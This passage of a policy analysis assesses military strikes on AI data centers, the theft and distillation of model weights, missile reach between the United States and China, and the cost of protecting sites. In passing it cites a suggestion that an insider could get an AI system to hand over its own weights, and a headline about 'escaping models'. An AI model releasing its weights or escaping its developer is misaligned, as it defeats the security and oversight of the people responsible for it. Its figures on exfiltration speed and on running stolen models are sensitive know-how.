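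That result depends on how much compute other users have, and their share may shrink. Epoch expects Anthropic and OpenAI to increase their shares rapidly over the next few years. A government that has already pooled its chips cannot gain by pooling them again. China may reach that position first, since CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* expects it to gather its chips in clusters of 100,000 or more so that at least one Chinese lab can nearly match the American ones. That would leave an attacker with fewer places to hit, as in *AI 2027*.

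Pooling chips would also take longer in practice than in a model that treats it as a single step. Companies own different kinds of chips, such as the accelerators Google designs for itself and the Nvidia ones many competitors use, and software written for one kind may run badly on another. Businesses and public services that relied on AI would suddenly lose it, and the government would have to decide which of them could keep some chips. A few months of confusion could matter as much as the weeks or months of delay in the replacement calculation.

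### Spreading training over many sites

A government that expected an attack could spread its chips across many sites so that no single strike would destroy much. But long distances between sites would slow the constant exchange of results that training requires. Engineers can reduce this problem by having the sites combine their results less often, usually with some loss of efficiency.

Reinforcement learning makes dispersal easier, because the copies of a model that attempt problems can run in separate buildings and send only their results to the site where the developer updates the model. An attacker would then have to find many ordinary-looking data centers instead of one enormous one. If it missed a few, training could continue more slowly.

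Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists dispersed training and hardened underground sites among the reasons attacks might fail to constrain American AI. Delaney, who mentored the compute-denial model's author, also gives the counterargument that most compute is currently concentrated and fairly easy to destroy, and that protecting it would take so much time, effort and money that China might catch up in the meantime. If so, a believable threat could slow a rival without any attack, by making it spend money on protection instead of chips.

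*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that some advances do not depend on large clusters in particular places, so threatening data centers seems unlikely to stop them.

### Comparing classes of target

A chip plant prints circuits on silicon with lithography machines, which use light to draw extremely fine patterns. A packaging plant then joins the processor to its memory before the chip goes to a data center. Attacks on these plants, on a data center or on its power supply would cause very different delays and harm different people. The times in the table are rough ranges because hardly anyone has had to replace such facilities after an attack.

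| Class of facility | Time to replace | Who else depends on it | Harm to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Up to two years for a new site, much less where spare capacity exists | Cloud customers at shared sites | Deaths among staff, loss of online services |
| Grid connections | Days with spare equipment, a year or more without it | Nearby homes, hospitals and factories | Blackouts |
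| On-site generation | Months to several years | Mainly the data center | Usually limited to the site |
| Chip plants | Two to four years, then more time to reach full output | Most of the world's electronics industry | Deaths among staff, worldwide economic losses |
| Packaging plants | Probably one to three years | Chip designers in several countries | Deaths among staff, shortages of advanced chips |
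| Lithography makers | Probably many years | Every maker of advanced chips | Shortages that develop slowly and last long |

Other countries share the facilities that take longest to replace. Data centers clearly belong to one side, but their owner can replace the lost computing fairly soon. Most of Amazon's customers in Bahrain, for example, moved their work elsewhere long before any full repair.

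A destroyed data center's power supply would be moderately hard to replace. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) uses a financial model of data centers to show that the time it takes to bring a site into operation affects its returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) paper identifies permits and queues for grid connections as major causes of delay. A government at war could remove both obstacles by giving a project priority. It could not so easily shorten the wait for large transformers or gas turbines, which manufacturers already struggle to supply.

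Attacks on power would also affect many people who have nothing to do with AI. Even a strike on a data center alone could disrupt the grid. Defense.info reports that grid operators warn the system was never built for the sudden loss of one massive facility. When a site that draws as much electricity as a city suddenly stops, operators must cut generation within seconds to keep the grid stable.

The civilian harm from destroying a data center depends on what runs there and is probably growing. According to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), American government agencies and infrastructure operators are rapidly adopting AI systems that act without human oversight, so an interruption could set off failures in other critical systems. Destroying a cluster used only for training would cause much less immediate disruption, but such clusters may become rarer as companies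 increasingly train models and serve customers on the same chips.

One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, so it is a technically attractive target. But attacking it would be politically absurd, because it would mean attacking a NATO member and slowing chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States all at once. In the compute-denial model, even attacks on the supply chain leave ASML and the makers of AI memory unharmed, so new chip plants could eventually replace the old ones.

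### Taiwan's role and "Broken Nest"

Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes them for Nvidia and other American designers. Stopping production in Taiwan, which China claims, would therefore be the quickest way to stop the growth of American compute. China would lose too, since the Nvidia chips it smuggles in or rents abroad come from the same plants. The United States could hardly attack TSMC to slow China, since American AI companies depend on TSMC far more than Chinese ones do. An American attack on China's chip supply would have to concentrate on plants in mainland China, while export controls limited what China could buy elsewhere.

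The best-known proposal to destroy TSMC was meant to deter China from invading Taiwan, not to slow AI. *Broken Nest* (McKinney and Harris, 2021), published in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*, suggests that Taiwan threaten to destroy its own chip industry immediately if China invades. McKinney and Harris wanted to avoid both fighting a great-power war and abandoning the island. According to Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwan should adopt a broken nest policy and destroy TSMC*, they thought American military threats were unlikely to deter China, which might win a war over the island.

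McKinney (2024) recalls in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* that the idea of semiconductor deterrence dates from a time of worldwide chip shortages, which had shown how much depended on Taiwan. The article claimed, as quoted in The National Interest's *Can America Prevent a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan?*, that without TSMC "China’s high-tech industries would be immobilized" just when China was at war. Swarajya reports a further suggestion that the threat would be stronger if Taiwan also announced plans to attack chip plants on the mainland.

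Elbridge Colby, whom President Trump later nominated to a senior Pentagon post, supported a different version of the idea. He said that destroying TSMC was imperative if China tried to capture it, and that the decision should not be left to Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump nominee favors destroying TSMC fabs if China invades Taiwan*. This is very different from Taiwan destroying its own factories to deny them to an invader, because an ally that destroys them may be sacrificing Taiwan's economy for its own advantage.

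Critics doubt that destroying TSMC's plants is necessary. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* argues that the United States doesn't need to bomb the company to keep China from taking it over. That is plausible, since a captured plant would still need foreign parts, materials and software. An article in The National Interest favors a chip embargo on China instead, and notes that Taiwan's armed forces need advanced chips for their missiles. Taiwan News reports that destroying the plants would also set off a major economic crisis.

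The growth of AI has made carrying out the "Broken Nest" threat more harmful to the United States than it would have been in 2021. Stopping TSMC would now cut off most of the supply of American accelerators. In the replacement calculation, a two-year halt delays American AI by as much as two years, while China could continue to expand slowly with chips from its own plants. China would not necessarily overtake the United States, which would still have a large lead in installed compute, and China's chipmakers would lack much foreign equipment. But an American leader would have more reason than before to avoid carrying out the threat, and Chinese leaders would know that.

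### The pace of algorithmic progress

Better methods can make up for missing chips, so the delay depends heavily on how fast developers improve their methods. If an attack destroyed 90 percent of a country's chips and no new ones arrived, the threefold yearly gain in efficiency that Scher and colleagues cite would make up the tenfold loss in about two years.

Effective compute could grow much faster if AI systems took over AI research. The median guess in Redwood Research's article is that it might grow a millionfold in the first year after AI fully automated the research, if people tried to go as fast as possible. Spread evenly over the year, that is a tenfold gain every two months. The same attack could therefore delay a rival by two years or by two months, depending on the assumed growth rate, which nobody can yet test.

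Both figures are too optimistic about the victim's recovery because they ignore the attack's effect on research. CNAS (2025) points out that developers need compute to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. A lab that had lost nine-tenths of its chips would have to abandon most of those experiments. The compute-denial model includes this effect and assumes diminishing returns, so a lab's last remaining tenth of its chips is worth much more to its research than any other tenth. This assumption seems reasonable but is hard to check, because no leading lab has lost so large a share of its chips.

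A slower pace of discovery would lengthen the delay from a strike. But it would also make the rival's breakthrough less imminent and give other countries longer to catch up, which would weaken the reason for striking. A faster pace would make the danger look more urgent but reduce the time gained by destroying chips.

### Building under attack and losing staff

The compute-denial model assumes that the victim spends whatever is needed to stay on its original construction schedule. The researcher acknowledges that investors and insurers would probably hesitate to back data centers that an enemy had begun to bomb, but thinks a government might pay instead. The cost would be very high. A Hoover Institution (2026) working paper puts the AI industry's planned spending at up to $9 trillion over five years, and lists the capacity of capital markets as one limit on AI's growth even in peacetime.

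In the replacement table, the delay in reaching ten times the old level grows from five weeks to ten months if half of the planned chips fail to arrive. Slower construction alone would cause more than eight of those months. An attack could therefore cause more delay by frightening investors than by destroying machines. Iran's attacks have not frightened most investors out of the Gulf, although Iran has not destroyed a finished AI cluster there.

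A victim could also move some construction abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes where to build frontier sites as an increasingly strategic choice. An attacker might hesitate to bomb a neutral country. But the host government could refuse to let the work continue once a war began, and the owner would have less control over who entered the building.

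The model does not account for workers. The Hoover paper puts the number of elite engineers and data scientists in the hundreds and says that electricians and other skilled construction workers are also limited in number. Most AI researchers work in offices away from the data centers, so an attack on compute would probably not kill them. Technicians and builders work at the sites. If a strike killed some of them, others might refuse to return, and the country might be unable to install its chips even if it had plenty. Foreign researchers might go home. The country could also gain staff if a national emergency brought engineers from competing companies into one project.

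### What the delay would be worth

An attack may undermine the attacker's reason for wanting more time. If a government fears domination by a rival with superintelligence, attacking would give that rival a strong reason to treat it as an enemy after recovering. If the government wants time to make AI safe, an attack could make that harder, because the victim would probably move its work into hardened military sites, where fewer outsiders could check its safety. The victim might also concentrate on the capabilities that would best protect it from another attack.

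The researcher considers a Chinese strike almost infeasible, because China would have to hit far more targets than the United States would. Attacking the supply of American chips would also cut off many of China's own chips, and an American counterstrike could leave China further behind than when it started. The United States needs a delay less while it leads, unless China has stolen the best American model and can run it on whatever chips survive.

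## Whether strikes can take back a stolen model

A preventive strike interrupts a rival's unfinished work. After a theft, the rival already has a finished model, and a strike can only hit the hardware the rival would use to run and improve it.

### Why nobody can undo the copying

Model weights are attractive to steal because a thief who has them can skip the training, according to a RAND (2024) report on securing weights that draws on interviews with 32 experts. The thief needs only enough compute to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure its developer chose before training. Many employees know the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights.

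RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Both leaks were public, so anyone could see that the weights could not be recalled. A government that stole a model would keep the theft secret, and the victim would not know how many copies existed or where they were.

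If the thief makes 20 copies and the victim has an independent 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, the victim has only about a 36 percent chance of destroying them all. Even then, it could not be sure that no other copies existed. These figures are invented, and 95 percent is very optimistic because a copy can fit in a desk drawer.

### How much hardware a stolen model needs

A model with one trillion weights of one byte each fills about one terabyte. Sixteen Nvidia H200 accelerators, with 141 gigabytes of memory each, have 2,256 gigabytes in total, so they can hold the weights and still have more than half of their memory free for running the model. A fleet of 100,000 such accelerators could run 6,250 copies. If a strike destroyed 90 percent of the fleet, the remaining 10,000 accelerators could run 625 copies.

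These proportions are realistic. Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a trillion weights at one byte each, and vLLM's guide *Kimi K2 Instruct* lists 16 H200s as a working setup. A thief might need even fewer. Kimi K2.6, a later version compressed to about half a byte per weight, takes up 594 gigabytes, according to Discoverer's *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, and runs on eight H200s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.6*. Using eight chips per copy instead of 16 would double the surviving copies to 1,250.

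American companies rarely disclose the size of their best models, which may be much larger. A model with ten trillion weights would need 160 accelerators at the same ratio, so the surviving fleet could run only 62 copies.

Counting copies also leaves out how many users can share each copy. An accelerator can apply the same weights to many requests at once, so NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.6* gives the model's speed per user, roughly 50 tokens (word fragments) a second. If each copy handled 50 tasks (an invented figure) at that speed, the 625 surviving copies could work on 31,250 tasks at a time and produce about 135 billion tokens a day, or roughly 100 billion words.

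A damaged fleet may lose a larger share of its output than of its chips, because operators get more work from each chip by connecting chips in large groups. LMSYS's *Deploying Kimi K2 with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes running Kimi K2 across 128 H200s, and reports that a similar arrangement on 96 accelerators had raised the output of DeepSeek-R1 fivefold over a simpler one. A strike that left only scattered groups of 16 chips would take away much of that gain.

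The example's biggest omission is the rest of the country's chips. ChinaTalk estimates that China has around 2.7 million H100 equivalents. Destroying 90 percent of them would leave 270,000, enough to run almost 17,000 copies of the model if the chips had as much memory as H200s. Many have less memory, and Chinese engineers would have to adapt the model to Huawei's chips. But destroying one fleet of 100,000 would remove less than 4 percent of the hardware that might run the stolen model.

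### Which uses a strike could limit

The table sorts the uses of a stolen model by the compute they need. The numbers of copies are rough guesses that assume each copy handles 50 tasks and runs on 16 accelerators.

| Use | Copies needed | Accelerators | Effect of losing 90% of a 100,000-chip fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying the model, advice on weapons | 1 to 10 | 16 to 160 | Almost none |
| Cyber operations | 10 to 300 | 160 to 4,800 | Little |
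| Automated AI research | Thousands, plus chips for experiments | 100,000 or more | Much slower until the thief replaces the chips |
| Use across the economy | Hundreds of thousands or more | Millions | Severe, though the fleet was too small to begin with |

A government's hackers could do a lot with little hardware. A unit running 1,000 AI agents at once would need 20 copies of the model, or 320 accelerators. Weaker models are already useful for hacking. A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China describes break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October. It cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese AI tool for testing network security, which ran on a DeepSeek model.

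Advice on weapons needs even less computing power, since one copy of the model could answer a whole team's questions. Anyone who holds the weights can remove the developer's safeguards. The House report puts the cost of doing that to one open Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute. But advice is only part of a weapons program, and a major power already has experts and laboratories. A stolen model might help a small state or a terrorist group more, if it obtained a copy from the thief.

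Automated AI research is different because the number of copies matters. Thousands of agents can try many ideas in parallel, and they need additional chips to test them. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI increased the share of its compute used for writing internal AI code a hundredfold in six months. A thief with 10,000 accelerators could still run tens of thousands of agents, but they would think of far more experiments than the remaining hardware could run.

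Using the stolen model across a whole economy would take the most chips. Running one agent constantly for each of 100 million workers would require two million copies of the model and 32 million accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* counts only 20.2 million AI chips ever made. A strike would delay the thief further, but the thief could not have reached this scale soon anyway.

A strike could slow automated research and widespread commercial use, but it could do almost nothing about espionage, hacking, weapons advice or study of the model's design. Bombing compute could therefore help a victim that mainly fears the thief will use the model to reach superintelligence first, though the delay might be only weeks if new chips kept arriving. A victim that mainly fears cyberattacks would do better to use its own copy of the model to find and repair the weaknesses that the thief will use the stolen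 copy to look for.

### Time after a theft

Before it can strike, the victim has to notice the theft. RAND expects the large size of frontier models to make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. But a thief could send out one terabyte in a month at about 3 megabits per second, which is less than many video streams use. An employee with a portable drive would not need the network. Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious insider could get an AI system to hand over its own weights to a foreign government.

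RAND defines five levels of security, from one that stops amateurs to one that could withstand a top-priority operation by a leading state. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers and weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guesses that most frontier companies are finishing the second level or settling into the third, and perhaps doing some work on the fourth. If that is right, a capable intelligence service could probably steal the weights, and the company might not find out for months. In *AI 2027*, a monitoring system catches the theft quickly, which is one of the story's more favorable assumptions for the victim.

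The thief, meanwhile, could start using the model within days. Moonshot promised to publish all 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model by July 27, 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*. On July 28 Hyperstack, a company that rents out accelerators, had the model running on 32 Nvidia H100s, an older chip that the official instructions did not list. It was answering requests eleven minutes after the software started, on hardware that cost $64 an hour. This is Hyperstack's account of its own work. Moonshot had also published the model for others to use, whereas a stolen model would come without support, and the thief might have to write some of the software to run it. That could take weeks, but the victim would also need weeks to establish who was responsible and prepare an attack. By then the thief could have put copies almost anywhere.

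A stolen model also loses value quickly. According to the House report, an American developer found in September 2026 that the newest open model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.AI) could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had seemed too dangerous for general release. Stealing its weights then would have gained China about five months in that one field.

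Suppose a stolen model is eight months ahead of the thief's own, a typical lag for Chinese models, and the victim takes three months to detect the theft, decide and strike. The strike could then deprive the thief of at most five months of large-scale use before its own models would have caught up. The victim's loss may last longer if the thief has already used the stolen model to improve later ones. The spies may also have taken research methods, which can leak through conversations or a visible screen, according to a separate RAND report.

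Delaney raises the possibility that a lagging country could keep stealing weights and so never fall far behind. It would then have less need for a preventive attack on the leader, but the leader would have more reason to retaliate. Delaney adds that a shortage of compute might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

Rented hardware could make up part of that shortage. Thirty-two accelerators are easy to rent, and a cloud company may not know which model a customer is running. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in an accelerator's memory, notes that companies already run models on rented chips and in shared data centers in many places. A thief could run a stolen model the same way to get hacking or weapons advice. Replacing 90,000 lost accelerators would be much harder to conceal, and American export controls could limit it. If the replacements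 were in Malaysia, for example, Washington could ask the Malaysian government to cut off the thief's access. That would take longer than a strike, but it would avoid attacking a country that had stolen nothing.

### Copying a model through its outputs

The best-documented copying so far has been through distillation, which is training a model on another model's outputs, rather than theft of weights. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

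In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse those three companies and Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, and say that Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. They think the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. Awareness is a weak basis for holding a government responsible, much weaker than proof that its spies carried out a theft.

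Distillation usually gives the copier less than stealing the weights would. In an April memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But the memo also said the copies lack the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

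A strike makes even less sense against distillation than against theft of weights. Distillation produces a new model from the copier's own work and the original model's answers, so there is no stolen file to destroy. The copier has often published the new model, too. The House report points out that a company can download such a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. American businesses already run Chinese models this way, so destroying every copy in China would still leave copies in the United States.

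The American response has been mild. TechRadar's *'Extraction and distillation'* reports that the State Department sent a cable accusing Chinese companies by name. The security agencies advised American developers to look for suspicious accounts, share information, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers. These measures can reduce future copying, whereas a strike could not take back what has already been copied.

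### Retaliation as punishment

A victim that cannot recover its model might still attack to punish the thief and discourage the next theft. Destroying data centers would certainly be expensive for the thief. Without a penalty, a government that can save months of work by stealing will probably continue.

Punishment works best when the other side can end it by complying, but a thief could not prove that it had deleted every copy of the weights. The victim would have to accept the thief's word and stop, or keep bombing with no clear end point. The victim could instead demand something it could observe, such as inspections or a limit on the thief's computing, but it would then be fighting for an arms control agreement rather than punishing a theft.

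A strike would also do far more damage than the theft. Copying a model kills nobody and leaves the owner able to use it. A strike would kill people at the site, destroy property on another country's soil and, if the countries were the United States and China, attack a nuclear power. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while the Stargate site that Iran has threatened in Abu Dhabi is a $30 billion project. These training costs understate the loss, because newer models may cost far more and the owner also loses the advantage of being the only one to have the model. But the two acts would look comparable only to a government that believed this advantage was close to decisive, and theft alone would be a weak basis for claiming self-defense.

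Delaney notes that states already treat cyberattacks as normal, while kinetic strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behavior. China therefore has little reason to expect bombing for espionage, so the prospect of it would do little to deter the theft. Washington could announce the penalty in advance, but Chinese leaders might doubt that an American president would risk a war over a stolen model.

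Tighter chip controls would affect the same uses of a stolen model as a strike, since automated research and widespread commercial use depend on a steady supply of accelerators. The controls act slowly, and smuggling weakens them, but they do not kill anyone, and the United States can relax them in exchange for concessions. Better security would help more, because it is the only one of these measures that can prevent the theft of the weights.

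A thief under attack could also retaliate easily by publishing the weights. Every government and criminal group with a few dozen accelerators could then run the model, which might be worse for the victim than a single rival having it.

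## Military assessments of reaching and defending AI sites

A government that still wanted to strike, either to retaliate for a theft or to prevent a breakthrough, would need many conventional weapons that could reach the rival's data centers. In the compute-denial model, a serious attack involves several dozen targets. Public assessments suggest that the United States could hit some sites deep inside China, at great risk and expense. China could hit few, if any, in the continental United States without using missiles that Americans might mistake for nuclear ones.

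### American reach into China

China's government has encouraged companies to build data centers in western regions where power is cheap, some of them more than 1,000 kilometers from the coast. Most American conventional cruise missiles have ranges of roughly 1,000 to 1,600 kilometers. Ships and aircraft would have to come close to China to launch them, and bombers might have to enter Chinese airspace to reach the most distant sites.

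American stealth bombers made a comparable flight in June 2025, when they flew from Missouri to bomb Iran's nuclear sites and returned. But Israel had spent the previous nine days attacking Iran's air defenses. China's air defenses are intact and much stronger, and earlier Pentagon reports describe its force of long-range anti-aircraft missiles as one of the largest in the world. The United States also had fewer than 20 of the stealth bombers.

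The nearest American bases are within range of Chinese weapons. In *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025*, its latest annual report to Congress, the Pentagon judges that Chinese strikes would probably be effective out to 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles (about 2,800 to 3,700 kilometers) from the mainland. That area includes Japan, the Philippines and Guam. The Pentagon also judges that Chinese radars can probably detect ships and aircraft well out into the western Pacific. The United States has promised to consult Japan before launching combat operations from Japanese territory, and a Japanese government might refuse to let that territory become a target over an American dispute about AI.

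The United States is also short of weapons. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Out of Ammo* (2026), the war with Iran has severely depleted American stocks of precision-guided munitions and air defense interceptors, and replacing them will take years. The report concludes that the United States no longer has enough weapons to counter China's growing arsenal in a war over Taiwan.

A campaign against data centers would draw on the same stocks of weapons. In a hypothetical example, an attacker that wanted to hit each of 40 sites with ten weapons, and expected half to get through, would need to fire 800. A second attack of the same size, after the owners made repairs, would bring the total to 1,600. Those weapons would be unavailable for the wider war that the attack might start.

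The Council on Foreign Relations recommends buying large numbers of cheap drones and similar weapons, which factories can produce much faster than advanced missiles. It wants them mainly for finding and hitting forces that attack Taiwan, so they would probably do little to help the United States reach targets in western China.

### China's long-range weapons

China has many conventional missiles, but it built most of them for a war in its own region. The Pentagon report lists the ranges of China's main land-attack systems. The figure for the bomber is the distance it can fly and still return, plus the range of the missile it carries.

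| Chinese conventional system | Range in kilometers | American territory or bases within range |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-range ballistic missiles and ground-launched cruise missiles | 1,500–2,000 | Bases in Japan and South Korea |
| DF-26 ballistic missile | 3,000–4,000 | Guam |
| H-6 bomber with land-attack missiles | 4,000–5,500 | Guam and parts of Alaska |
| DF-27 ballistic missile | 5,000–8,000 | Alaska, Hawaii and part of the continental Northwest |

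China's DF-27 is the important exception. A ballistic missile is launched upward by a rocket and then falls toward its target, and it counts as intercontinental if its range exceeds about 5,500 kilometers. Until recently, countries were known to have put only nuclear warheads on operational intercontinental missiles. Erickson (2025), in *China's DF-27 Conventional ICBM & ASBM*, points out that the Pentagon report makes China the first country publicly assessed to have fielded one with a conventional warhead. He concludes that the American homeland is no longer safe from conventional missiles.

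The new Chinese missile threat covers a small part of the United States. The Tribune's *Chinese military threat grows according to Pentagon report* describes the area within reach as the northwest of the continental United States. Virginia and Texas, which have many of the country's data centers, are roughly 9,000 kilometers or more from the nearest Chinese territory. Only some versions of the missile have the longest range.

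China may not have many DF-27s either. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, citing The Washington Times, reports that General James Adams, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told Congress that China had about 3,450 missiles in 2025, including 550 DF-26s and about 400 intercontinental ballistic missiles. UNIAN gives no separate number for the DF-27. Most of China's intercontinental missiles carry nuclear warheads, and China would presumably want its few conventional ones for American bases and ships in a war over Taiwan.

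Bombers would have to cross the Pacific undetected. American and Canadian fighters intercepted Chinese and Russian bombers patrolling near Alaska in July 2024. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) still counts the oceans among America's advantages, but says China, Russia and North Korea are all developing new ways to strike the homeland.

Nobody knows how well Chinese forces would perform, because China has not fought a major war since 1979. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether they are ready for battle, drawing partly on the experience of foreign pilots, sailors and soldiers who have encountered them. The Pentagon reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, has fired two commanders of the missile force in an anticorruption campaign, and that corrupt procurement contributed to faults such as malfunctioning lids on missile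 silos. It also says the campaign could eventually improve the force.

For now, China can attack American data centers more easily through networks than from the air. The Pentagon thinks Chinese cyberattacks could disrupt critical infrastructure in parts of the United States for days to weeks. A few days without power would barely delay an AI company's research, so a Chinese government that wanted to delay it by many months would have to do something more drastic.

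### Missiles that could be nuclear

Another drawback of using the DF-27 to bomb a data center is that the United States could mistake the strike for a nuclear attack. In *Quoted in Washington Times Article* (2026), Erickson reproduces a report that the missile can carry either conventional or nuclear warheads. American satellites would detect the launch but not the type of warhead. The American president would have to decide how to respond before the missile landed, in perhaps half an hour or less.

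Delaney raises the same difficulty about two older Chinese missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B. China seemingly could not use either one in a way that showed Americans the attack was not nuclear, which might make it especially reluctant to try. The DF-27 can carry a conventional warhead far enough to reach American soil, but nothing about the missile would show Americans in flight that the warhead was conventional.

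The direction of the attack could make this worse. Washington State, which the DF-27 can reach, has a base for submarines that carry nuclear missiles. A missile aimed at a data center in the region might look like the start of an attack on American nuclear forces.

China notified the United States before it test-fired an unarmed intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024. But if it announced before a real attack that the warheads were conventional, it would lose the advantage of surprise, and the Americans would have no reason to believe the announcement.

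The United States could wait before responding, because a handful of missiles could not destroy its nuclear forces and submarines at sea would survive to retaliate. This is a good reason to think one ambiguous launch would not automatically lead to nuclear war. The reasoning is weaker if China launches dozens of missiles, as it might have to do to cause a long delay in US AI development.

The United States could hardly count on shooting down every intercontinental missile fired at its data centers. The blogger pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, puts the number of US interceptors for such missiles at 44 and each one's chance of success at about 55 percent. If the chances are independent, firing four interceptors at one missile gives a 96 percent chance of stopping it, but the supply runs out after 11 missiles. The interceptors are also the country's main protection against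 a nuclear attack by North Korea, so a president might not want to use them up to save data centers.

China could also mistake a conventional American attack for a nuclear one. American stealth bombers can carry nuclear bombs, and one of China's three large missile silo fields is in Inner Mongolia, which also has the country's best-documented AI site. According to the Pentagon, Chinese satellites can reportedly detect a launched intercontinental missile within 90 seconds and alert a command center within three or four minutes. China is working toward launching its own missiles before an incoming strike lands. Responding that quickly would leave its leaders less time to find out that an attack is conventional.

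### Russia and attacks from close by

Russia has less at stake in the race for the best AI, but Delaney suggests it may have more reason than China to sabotage the leader because it has little hope of competing. Its long-range bombers can fire conventional cruise missiles, which it has used heavily against Ukraine. The potential targets most exposed to Russia are in Europe. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, note that companies are building large data centers in Norway, Sweden and Finland, where power is plentiful and the climate is cool. They expect Russia to threaten such sites mainly with "gray-zone" attacks, hostile acts short of open war, unless it is already fighting NATO.

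Ukraine showed in June 2025 that an attacker can hit distant, defended targets without long-range weapons. To attack Russian bombers, its security service smuggled more than 100 small drones into Russia and launched them close to several air bases, one of them in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10.

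This operation is weaker evidence that drones could stop an AI program. Parked bombers are exposed, and Russia no longer makes the types it lost, whereas an AI company can buy more chips and move work to another site. Ukraine also took about 18 months to prepare the operation, and it would be hard to repeat once defenders knew what to look for. The models of lost computing suggest that a single raid on a few data centers would gain the attacker very little time.

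A covert attack might appeal to a government that wants to avoid open war, and Delaney ranks unattributed sabotage as much less severe than missile strikes. But secrecy works against most of the reasons for attacking, because the victim of a strike meant to punish a theft or enforce an agreement has to know who did it and why. Secrecy suits only an attacker whose sole aim is to delay its rival.

The victim might also blame the wrong country. Vogt and Kollars expect terrorists and other groups to see data centers as symbols of the West, so there could be many suspects. After explosions damaged the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, police made no arrests for nearly three years. A president whose largest AI site had burned down would face pressure to respond within days, and might guess based on who had most to gain. Ukraine's operation did not create this problem because the two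 countries were at war and Ukraine claimed responsibility at once.

### What protection would cost

Companies have so far made their sites larger and easier to find. Vogt and Kollars list plans for an 11-gigawatt campus in Texas, a 7.2-gigawatt one in Montana, and a site in Utah that would cover 40,000 acres and have its own gas pipeline. If the Texas campus is ever finished, it could use almost three-quarters as much power as all the computing equipment in Epoch's current inventory of 96 sites. Vogt and Kollars call such places national strategic assets that need defending. They also think sites inside the United States or China get some protection from their location, since only a very aggressive enemy would attack them there.

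Spreading the chips over more sites, the obvious response to the threat of attack, makes training less efficient and air defense harder. An army can put its best defenses around three enormous campuses but not around 300 ordinary buildings. A very large campus also has some of the advantages of dispersal, because its halls may be far enough apart for most of them to survive a small attack.

Interceptors are already scarce, so each one the army assigned to a data center would leave one fewer for a base or a city. A modern interceptor can cost about $4 million, while the Iranian drones that hit Amazon's buildings in the Gulf cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Guns and jamming are much cheaper, but American law generally bars private companies from shooting down or jamming drones, so the government would have to provide the protection or change the law.

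Burial and reinforced construction protect against more kinds of attack, but they are slow and expensive. Brookings warns that even combined with jamming and air defenses, they may not reliably protect a site against a sustained swarm of cheap drones or the loss of its power supply. Brookings gives no prices, but if protection added 10 percent to the cost of building, a $16 billion site like the one in Michigan that Vogt and Kollars mention would need another $1.6 billion. The Hoover Institution puts the whole industry's plans at up to $9 trillion over five years, so the same 10 percent could add up to $900 billion, about what the United States spent on its armed forces in 2025.

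Few companies would willingly pay to protect their data centers from attack. Owners have some reason to, because ordinary property insurance does not cover acts of war, but the main benefit of a sturdier AI industry goes to the country as a whole. A company that paid for thick walls would also have higher costs than a competitor that did not. The U.S. government could require or subsidize protection, but either would be unpopular. Brookings notes that some counties have already stopped new data centers and some states are considering doing the same, partly because residents resent their effects on electricity bills. China's government could more easily order its companies to pay.

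Stockpiling spare transformers, cooling units and other parts looks like the best value. The stock would shorten repairs after a storm or fire as well as an attack, so companies would have their own reasons to share the cost. Spare accelerators are a worse investment because newer ones quickly make them obsolete.

Hendrycks and colleagues advise building AI data centers far from cities, which may cost companies nothing extra. According to Vogt and Kollars, two-thirds of planned American facilities are already set for rural areas because energy is cheaper there. A remote location does not, however, make the buildings any harder to destroy.

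### Building abroad

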